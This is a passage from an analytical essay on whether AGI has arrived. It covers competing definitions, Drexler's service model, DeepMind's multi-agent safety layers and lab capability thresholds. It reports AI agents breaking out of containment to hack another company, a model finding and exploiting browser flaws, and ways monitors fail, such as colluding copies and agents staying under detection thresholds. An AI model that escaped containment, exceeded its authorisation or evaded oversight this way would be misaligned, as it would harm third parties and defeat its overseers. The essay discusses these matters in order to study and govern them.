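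Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation of the kind Turing proposed as a test. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think language models have reached the first two, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all humans from counting as generally intelligent.

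Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes replies to common objections to calling current models generally intelligent. One objection is that the models learn inefficiently. The reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. Another is that the models have no goals of their own, to which the reply is that an oracle could answer every question correctly, and so be intelligent, without ever speaking first. The replies also address the models' lack of a body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was thought no less intelligent for it.

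The chess reply shows how much the dispute depends on the definition of intelligence. Chollet would agree that the two masters play equally well, but say that the faster learner is more intelligent.

### The reply in Nature and the premises on each side

Marcus replied in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. The longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and his colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence that carries over to new situations. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and companies increasingly train their models on material that resembles the tests.

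The table separates premises that stipulate a word's meaning from premises that evidence could overturn. Some premises fit neither group because they concern what should count as evidence.

| Side | Premise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is here | A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can | Definition |
| AGI is here | It needs no body, no goals of its own and no human-like way of learning | Definition |
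| AGI is here | People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, so they should judge machines the same way | Rule of evidence |
| AGI is here | Language models perform at expert level in many domains | Testable |
| AGI is not here | General intelligence means robust competence in new situations | Definition, defended by a claim about history |
| AGI is not here | Benchmark scores don't predict how a model performs when conditions change | Testable |
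| AGI is not here | The same behaviour can come from very different processes, so behaviour alone is not enough | Rule of evidence |
| AGI is not here | Current models become unreliable when conditions change | Testable |

The claim about history is only partly right. Gubrud's 1997 definition did include the ability to acquire general knowledge, but it also required usefulness in industry and war, so the term has included a practical test from the start. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter as a model of the original meaning, but Legg and Hutter's formula scores only an agent's behaviour and its results, which fits poorly with the view that behaviour isn't enough.

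In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out a weakness in the other side's definitions. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. They can avoid this inconsistency by saying that moving one's limbs isn't a "cognitive" task, but then the answer depends on what counts as "cognitive", as one would expect from Mitchell's essay. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related criticism that Chen and his colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

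Philosophers disagree most about what counts as evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument of Chen and his colleagues to functionalism, a theory that defines minds by what they do and not by what they are made of. Tim Maudlin, another commenter at Daily Nous, imagines an enormous table that lists a good answer to every possible question. The table would behave perfectly without understanding anything. This shows that intelligence can't simply mean good behaviour, but it is less helpful as a guide to real machines. A table covering every 100-character message in a 30-character alphabet would need about 10<sup>148</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, so a system small enough to build has to get most of its answers some other way.

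Maudlin's better point is that human-like text from a language model is weaker evidence than the same text from a person, because we know that companies have trained models to produce it. Similarly, shoppers judge fruit at a glance, but they would look more closely if they knew that skilled people had spent years making convincing fakes.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues try to show that the difference in process matters in practice. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident ratings even if the input included a warning about the uncertainty. This is the best evidence in the reply because it identifies a situation where someone relying on the model would go wrong.

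Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Both might reflect unreliable models, but could equally reflect slow managers, old software or caution about the law. A forecast made in 2025 is also little evidence about later models.

### After Astra

Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI. Chen and his colleagues had reached their conclusion seven months earlier, so it didn't depend on Astra. The model was more of a challenge to the sceptics, because it did well at learning unfamiliar games. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and the efficiency of adapting, and leaves out many other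 parts of AGI. That is fair, but the sceptics had stressed the abilities it does measure.

Marcus called the result "extraordinarily vindicating". In one game, Astra had written itself compact notes on the layout and on what each control did, which he took to be the kind of symbolic model of the world he had recommended for nearly a decade. The notes support his view that symbols help but fit less well with his doubts about the industry's methods, although he points out that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works. He now thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. As far as he knew on the day of the launch, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

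He was harsher about Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as calling the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He offered a ten-point definition and said that Astra met one or two of the points.

Independent tests give him some support. Live Science reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found no overall gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on its general index, and declines in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. OpenAI measured a fall in Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 12.2% to 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92% to 51%. The two tests must be counting very different things. Both show an improvement, but a rate of 51% is still high enough to be consistent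 with the overconfidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe. Astra seems to learn well in some new situations and remain unreliable in others. Whether that makes it "general" depends on how reliable a system must be to count as general.

LeCun has changed his mind less. Speaking at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he said that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). Astra's success at simple games doesn't refute the objection that they don't understand the physical world. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes an older claim of his that is harder to defend, that these models have gigantic memory and retrieval but don't invent new solutions. Even Quattrociocchi and colleagues grant that language models have correctly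 solved some open problems in mathematics. A sceptic could answer that the solutions recombine known methods, but so does much of human mathematics.

### Safety by design

If language models can't become strong AI, their dangers are those of an unreliable tool that people trust too much or deliberately misuse. Marcus warns of the "Eliza effect", the tendency to credit programs with human qualities, and of AI-drawn wiring diagrams that could kill someone who followed them. The matching safety work is to test products in the conditions where people will use them, make models indicate when their answers are uncertain, and hold companies responsible for failures, none of which requires a theory of superintelligence.

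For stronger systems, LeCun wants a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI. The system would learn a world model, an internal simulation of how its surroundings behave, from video and other sensory data. His architecture for this, JEPA, predicts a compact summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel or word. The system would then use the model to imagine the results of possible actions, and choose a plan that meets its objective without violating constraints that its engineers had built in. One simple way to write this is:

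$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\,C(\hat{s}(a))\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_i(\hat{s}(a))\le 0\ \text{ for every } i$$

- $a$ is a possible plan, and $a^{*}$ is the one the system chooses.
- $\hat{s}(a)$ is the future that the world model predicts if the system follows the plan.
- $C$ measures how far that future falls short of the objective.
- Each $G_i$ is a constraint, or guardrail, such as a limit on how close a robot's arm may come to a person's face. A positive value means that the plan breaks it.

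A language model's good behaviour depends on its training, which a cleverly worded request can sometimes get round. In LeCun's design, no request could remove the guardrails, because the system would check every plan against them before acting.

The main objection is that the guardrails can fail if the engineers word them badly or the system predicts wrongly. Suppose a household robot considers 1,000 plans that are quick but harmful, and its model wrongly clears 1% of them, so ten pass the check. If those ten are quicker than every safe plan, and the objective rewards speed, the robot will choose one of them. A 1% error rate makes a harmful choice certain in this case because searching for the quickest plan favors the harmful ones the model missed. Engineers could find and repair many such failures in a household robot, but they would have less opportunity to do so with a system that could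 outwit them.

The design also pursues an explicit objective and plans far ahead, as the argument for instrumental convergence assumes a system will. A chatbot fits that description much less well. Alliancy's report ends by suggesting something similar: if, as LeCun holds, only an intelligence superior to ours would bring the dangers that Amodei describes, then the world models LeCun hopes to build would seem to be the ones to worry about.

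LeCun told his audience in Paris that an intelligence greater than ours will probably emerge eventually, but not within three years, and that mass cyberattacks or bioterrorism directed by such a system are unrealistic in the short term. He wants governments to regulate uses of AI, such as medicine and transport, under existing rules, and he considers Amodei's call to restrict open-source models an attempt to capture the market. Marcus has argued for much stricter control. In 2023 he told the US Senate that AI products should pass a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do. On the day Astra launched, he doubted that the world was ready and was troubled by signs that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier systems.

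Both men have a low opinion of language models, but they disagree about what that means for safety. LeCun's reassurance holds only if a system must surpass people in general ability before it can do large-scale damage. OpenAI says that Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Attackers who obtained a similar model could use it this way even if it did not understand how a glass falls off a table.

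## Views that reject a single scale of strength

LeCun and Marcus rate language models lower than the models' makers do, but they still judge one system at a time by how close it is to general intelligence. Other writers doubt that this is a useful question. Some expect general ability to arise from many systems together, none of which is general on its own. Others think a system's power over the world matters more than its ability, and that people decide how much power it gets. A third group believes that every scale of intelligence contains hidden decisions about what is worth building.

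### Ability spread across many systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a way to get the benefits of AGI without building a single machine that can do everything. Its "comprehensive AI services" are a collection of AI systems that can together do any task, including developing new services. "Comprehensive" means roughly what "general" means in AGI, but it describes the whole collection rather than each system. One service might translate, another might design chips and a third might coordinate the others. Each could be far better than any human at its own job but unable to do the other jobs.

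Drexler accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and finds it reassuring, because it means a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that takes limited time and resources to finish. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would still take in one text, produce another and stop. Seizing more computers would only interfere with that task, though it would help a system with open-ended plans for the distant future.

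He also thinks recursive self-improvement doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself. AI research consists of many tasks, such as inventing training methods, designing chips and building tests, and none of them requires competence at everything. If AI can take over human tasks one after another, it can take over these too. Progress could then become extremely fast even if every system was a fixed piece of software. Engineers could test each version before releasing it and have independent systems look for faults in one another's designs.

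Drexler thought such services could help criminals, please people while harming them, or build the self-directed agents that Bostrom feared. He thought someone would probably build such an agent unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that by then the world would have powerful services to defend itself with.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to AI agents that can use tools and message each other. They call their scenario "patchwork AGI". Suppose a customer orders a financial analysis from agent A. Agent A asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to find trends, and agent A combines the results into a report. The group can do an analysis that none of its members could do alone. A group with enough agents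 of enough kinds might be able to do any task that people routinely perform, which is how Tomašev and colleagues define AGI. They expect companies to move in this direction because a cheap specialised agent is often good enough and the best general model is too expensive for most jobs.

Drexler mostly describes systems that engineers assemble on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about an unplanned patchwork of agents that nobody recognises at first. It might grow slowly as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work. A sudden appearance would be a problem for Google DeepMind's other safety plan, which relies on approximately continuous progress. Each model might be hardly better than its predecessor while the group could suddenly do much more, and tests of individual models would miss the change. Tomašev's team therefore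 proposes watching for tasks that groups can do and their members can't, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. A group that hired people for narrow jobs would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives.

Their safety agenda resembles the regulation of a financial market, and it has four layers of defence.

| Layer | Example | How it could fail |
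|---|---|---|
| Market design | An agent deposits a bond before taking on a risky task, and loses it by acting maliciously | Safety checks cost money, so careless agents can undercut careful ones |
| Safety of each agent | Overseers can stop an agent and everything it has delegated to others | The delegated work may be hard to trace |
| Monitoring | Software watches for sudden rises in what groups of agents can do | Agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold |
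| Regulation | The law holds a group of agents liable much as it holds a company liable | Whoever captures the enforcement system could switch it off |

Each agent would also have a verified identity traceable to a legal owner, and a registered role that limits its permissions. A data analyst, for example, might be able to read certain databases but not run code. Fees would discourage agents from harming the others. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee for making other agents' searches slower and less accurate.

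*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent markets by whether someone designed them and by how freely they interact with the human economy. By default, nobody will design the market and it will be fully open, so agents will take part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues would prefer a designed market with a few guarded openings to the human economy. They admit that every opening that makes the market useful also gives a dangerous group of agents a possible way out, and that agents could overwhelm the people meant to approve their actions.

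Several layers protect better than one only if they don't all miss the same attacks. If each of the four misses one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past them all, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Shared weaknesses are a real danger when the agents and the AI systems that oversee them are versions of the same model. Tomašev and colleagues count this similarity as an advantage because copies of one model can coordinate easily, but it would also help them collude or make them more likely to fail together.

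### Do buyers want a single agent?

Drexler claimed that self-directed AGI agents "offer no compelling value" because services could do all the same work. But many buyers seem to want such an agent. Someone who wants to get richer would pay for a system that earns money without supervision, and Drexler names money-maximising agents as a particularly difficult problem.

Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's safety plan, doubted in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence* that services would stay competitive. He expected them to come first because they need less computing power, but he thought the lesson of deep learning was that one system trained on a whole task usually works better than one assembled from parts.

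The spread of foundation models after 2019 made this doubt more serious. Companies train these models once on very broad data and then adapt them to many uses. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, points out that the report didn't discuss them. Suppose automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion, and companies would automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost only about $1.1 trillion. Automation could therefore spread quite quickly from almost no tasks to almost all of them, and only a few companies could afford to build the general models. The essay still predicts specialised products, because smaller models cost less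 to run.

Today's industry looks much like this, with a few general models behind many products. Drexler was therefore more accurate about how people would use AI than about how companies would make it. In a follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he applied his framework to large language models and still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. He can fairly say that a general model isn't the same as a self-directed agent, since it can translate a letter for one customer and stop.

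His answer about autonomy is less convincing. He concedes that competition may force people to hand over quick tactical decisions, but he expects them to keep strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and they have time to assess advice. This seems plausible for a government, but less so for a small company that can't afford a strategist and whose rivals let AI decide. The objection is weaker against the proposals for regulating agent markets, because the agents that buyers prefer will still deal with one another and need identities and permissions, however general they are.

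### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that greater ability automatically brings greater control over the world. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people before farming, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. If human power comes mostly from knowledge and tools, a machine's score on an intelligence test is a poor predictor of its power. People can also use AI as a tool to increase their own power.

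Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor a scientific breakthrough. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They distinguish several stages between an invention and its effects. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, and people then adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. A sudden advance at the first stage doesn't remove the delays at the others, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last for decades in much of the economy.

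Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against the paperclip maximiser. They argue that a company wouldn't put an AI in charge of anything important until it had done well at less important work, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will misunderstand its orders, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's fear that a machine will understand perfectly well and behave itself until it can win. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system's owners can also limit its access, monitor it, audit it and install automatic shut-offs. Google DeepMind's second line of defence relies on similar measures, so the remaining dispute is over whether they would work against a system that is cleverer than its operators.

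In a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first explosion was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. If people define AGI by its abilities, its arrival will have little immediate effect because it won't yet be widely adopted. If they define it by its economic effects, nobody will be able to confirm its arrival until long afterwards. A company's announcement that it has built AGI is therefore no guide to how businesses should plan or what governments should do.

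Huang's announcement in September 2026 fits this argument because learning that Astra "is AGI" would add nothing to what its test results show. A contract can make such a declaration important, as the one between OpenAI and Microsoft did, but only because the parties agreed to this. The argument doesn't show that AI has no important thresholds. For example, the AI Futures Project's "automated coder" would have its first effects inside the company that built it, where most of the usual delays in adoption wouldn't apply.

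### Resilience before restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent much of the harm from AI and recover from the rest. They contrast it with non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in few hands, for example by requiring licences or forbidding companies to release a model's weights. They doubt that such restrictions can last, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies. If everyone depended on the same few models, a single flaw or security breach could affect all of society, and outside researchers would have less chance to find it first.

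Narayanan and Kapoor think many defences work better outside the model. A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing e-mail from a request for a fraudulent one. The recipient's e-mail provider can see where the message came from and where its links lead, so it has a better chance of stopping the fraud. They also support rules on reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and better tools for finding and repairing software flaws. These measures would be useful even if their forecast about AI were wrong.

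The argument is strongest where defenders can act quickly. If a model finds a flaw in a browser and the browser's maker can distribute a repair within a week, defenders gain a lot from access to the model. An engineered virus is harder to counter, because developing and producing a vaccine takes months and people die in the meantime. Restricting a model's biological abilities might be worthwhile even if the restriction lasted only two years, provided governments used the time to prepare.

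Critics also object that a capable system may gain power that nobody gave it. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked into another company, which no one had authorised them to do. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that resilience means learning from the breakout and strengthening both the containment and the target's security. That answer is reasonable as long as the attacks leave enough time and enough of society intact to make the repairs.

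In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Late that year, they wrote a joint article for *Asterisk* magazine with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The argument about adoption still applies to present systems, but this concession means that the case for calm also depends on a forecast that much stronger systems are not close.

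### The values inside a definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy", for example, describes the condition of a body and implies that the condition is good. Similarly, someone who lists the abilities that make a machine intelligent has decided which abilities are worth having, even if the list looks purely technical.

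OpenAI's Charter counts only economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped devise a test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Both standards favour profitable abilities. Handling an insurance company's paperwork would count towards the Charter's definition, while helping a woman wash her elderly father, which she now does unpaid, might not. The "Levels of AGI" grid covers more than economically valuable tasks but leaves out physical ones, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find no explanation for this. A test proposed by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could do very well by one of these standards and fail another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard such choices as mistakes, but want people to make them openly and let more of the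 public take part.

They also warn against treating intelligence as a single hidden quantity. Some psychologists explain the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests by a general factor called *g*. But several causes that occur together, such as good schooling and experience of taking tests, could also produce the correlation. Anyone who combines an AI's scores into one number should be equally careful about assuming that it measures something inside the machine.

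Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and ask researchers to give up AGI as the field's main goal. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. OpenAI's different definitions illustrate three:

- **Illusion of consensus.** The Charter's economic test and the profit threshold in the company's leaked agreement with Microsoft set different goals. People who hear that OpenAI is pursuing AGI may wrongly assume that they all have the same goal in mind.
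- **Goal lottery.** Luck or incentives can determine which goal wins. A profit threshold suits two companies, but this is no evidence of its scientific or social merit.
- **Normalized exclusion.** Two companies chose a target for a technology that is supposed to affect everyone, and the people it would affect had no say.

An imaginary hospital illustrates the others. It wants to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it buys a "general medical intelligence" that has done well on exam questions:

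- **Supercharging bad science.** Nobody has shown that exam marks predict how well the system will work on a ward, and the claim that it has "medical intelligence" is too vague for an experiment to refute.
- **Generality debt.** The hospital never decided exactly what the system should do, because it assumed that a general system would cope with anything. It will have to decide later, when changes are more expensive.
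- **Presuming value-neutrality.** The hospital tries two versions on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. Version A misses ten of them and raises no false alarms, so it is right 99% of the time. Version B misses only two but raises 48 false alarms, so it is right 95% of the time. Choosing A for its higher score assumes that missing a case of sepsis is no worse than raising a false alarm.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals and giving a larger role to other disciplines and to the people whom AI affects. They admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, and they credit "Levels of AGI" with separating several disagreements that others had conflated. But they think the term has too much cultural weight to be rescued, because people who want more money or power can attach any utopia or disaster to it. They also worry that publicity may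 turn the ARC tests, which Chollet hoped would encourage new approaches, into another race for the highest score. The excitement over Astra's 99.9% suggests that this worry was justified.

### The ideology behind AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticise the motives for building AGI more directly in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Gebru and Torres believe inspired much of the race to build AGI. They trace these movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same discriminatory attitudes persist. They also argue that companies use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid answering for harm to marginalised groups.

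This history can help explain why some people want AGI, but it can't show whether AGI is possible or dangerous, because people with bad motives can still make correct forecasts. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. For example, they can use recordings of emergency calls to test a program that transcribes them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that such testing is very hard for a system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment, because it has no standard operating conditions. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks.

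People who hold this view prioritize the harms that AI is already causing and the question of who gets to set its goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention that companies sell tools for predicting crime or choosing job applicants without adequate evidence that they work. They also object that few universities can afford the computing power that large companies use, which gives those companies a great advantage in deciding what the field works on.

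Their opponents can reply that companies will pursue AGI even if it is a bad goal, so somebody has to study what happens if they succeed, and that studying AGI doesn't endorse it any more than a government endorses a rival's weapons programme by studying it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could largely agree, since their argument is about what researchers should try to build. They would presumably want researchers to ask specific questions, such as whether a model can break into a bank, rather than whether it is AGI. The reply is stronger against anyone who treats the ideology behind AGI as a reason to ignore warnings about it. Building well-scoped systems also does little to help with the general models that millions of people already use.

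### Different reasons for dropping the scale

Suppose a company releases an agent that can run an office's correspondence, accounts and purchasing. Drexler would probably divide the job among several limited services, and Tomašev and colleagues would ask who owns the agent and what it may do without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor would let offices adopt it at their own pace, with audits and incident reports, and would oppose letting only a few approved companies offer such agents. Gebru and Torres would ask why the company had built something so hard to test, and whether the office's clerks had any say.

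These critics also disagree about whether AGI matters. Tomašev and colleagues want to detect its arrival, while Narayanan and Kapoor deny that its arrival would be a milestone. Drexler anticipates services at a superintelligent level and recommends using them to make AI safer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather divide the field's computing power among many goals other than AGI.

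## Specific dangerous capabilities as the trigger for safety duties

The largest AI companies also base their safety policies on specific dangerous capabilities rather than on whether a model is AGI. These policies require extra safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold, a stated level of one hazardous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks.

The main argument for this approach is that AI can become dangerous before it becomes general. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would be dangerous even if it couldn't run a shop or learn a new game. Maas applies the same reasoning to law in the Institute for Law & AI's review. He argues that public safety depends on how AI affects society and whether dangerous abilities have emerged, and that a system need not be fully general to have them. He also warns that people may always describe "real AGI" as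 just around the corner and rarely as already in production. Regulators who wait for it could therefore wait a long time.

### What the companies measure

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* starts with threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could contribute to severe harm. It tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber attack, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in one of these areas could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It also needs them while developing a Critical model, since such a model could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

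Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies but list different dangerous capabilities. All three companies revise their policies often, so the table gives the version of each policy.

| Company and version | Abilities covered | Example of a threshold | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attack; AI self-improvement | Helps a novice create a known biological threat (High) | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical |
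| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | Significantly helps someone with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The same weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; AI research; reasoning that could defeat human oversight | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms | Matching security for the weights, and a reviewed argument that the model is safe enough to release |

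The same model could cross a threshold at one company and not at another. A model that excelled at hacking and nothing else would have triggered safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Anthropic's 2025 policy only marked cyber attacks for further investigation. The thresholds for AI research also fit poorly on these lists of specific capabilities, because an AI that could do all of a research team's work would need so many abilities that this "specific" capability would be hard to distinguish from general capability.

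Companies also have to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Under this approach, a company has to show that a model is harmless to avoid the stricter safeguards, which matters a great deal when thresholds use vague words like "significantly".

### How Astra came to be "Critical"

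OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber security in February 2026. Six months later, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

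- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found its two previously unknown V8 flaws during this test. In expert-led assessments, it produced a file that took over a computer when opened in a well-protected browser. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account complete control of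 the system.

These are impressive attacks, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and its published examples cover only a browser and an operating system, too few to count as "many" critical systems. The phrase "expert-led" also makes it unclear how much help Astra had. Applying the threshold therefore required judgment. OpenAI may have more evidence than it published, or it may have decided that a doubtful case should count as Critical.

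The rating first affected OpenAI's own work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff encrypted the saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. Monitors watched every task in which Astra used tools and could call in a person to stop it, and new versions had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them. OpenAI paused any work that didn't comply. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because OpenAI had already begun tightening its controls after its agents broke into another company that summer.

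OpenAI also restricted the public release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend access later to people doing defensive work. It also trained Astra to resist tricks for getting forbidden help with hacking. In a test, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement but would be poor protection by itself. If each attempt's success were independent of the others, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds programs that look for dangerous requests, and makes the model more cautious with suspicious accounts.

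The safeguards can disrupt ordinary users' work. The monitors can wrongly flag a long task unrelated to security as unauthorised activity and halt it. Defenders also lose time if they have to wait for access to the best tool for finding flaws in their own software.

The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for not having worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI was still strengthening its rules when it already had a model that might need them, which supports the criticism. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing another version of the framework. Still, the rating changed how OpenAI stored Astra and who could use its strongest features, while Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" two days later had no effect on either.

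### The AGI clause

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had attained AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starts in July 2019, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment and said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes a later description from OpenAI's website. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company would decide when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI systems. OpenAI said Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI to the non-profit "and the rest of humanity".

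The only public definition was in OpenAI's Charter, and it is too vague to settle a dispute between two companies. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises a report by The Information that the companies had added the profit threshold of about $100 billion, the most that early investors were entitled to receive. In the wording Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems must have "the ability to generate" those profits. OpenAI might therefore have been able to declare AGI before earning the money, but someone would have had to judge its earnings forecast.

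OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. By then, a declaration would have fewer consequences, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those that came after AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed.

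Two months later, the companies dropped the trigger. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032, but other companies could now have one. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied, and Huxiu reports that Brockman confirmed in September that the Microsoft agreement was no longer tied to AGI.

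If the October 2025 terms had still applied when Astra came out, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to call it AGI, and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The panel would have had to choose between definitions that lead to opposite conclusions from the same test results. A fixed date in 2030 avoids that dispute, but it does nothing to serve the original clause's purpose, which was meant to keep an extraordinarily powerful technology from becoming the property of investors.

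### Computing power and the EU AI Act

The October 2025 agreement also contained a more measurable trigger. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration of AGI, computing power thresholds would apply to its models. The European Union's AI Act also uses computing power, but for a different purpose.

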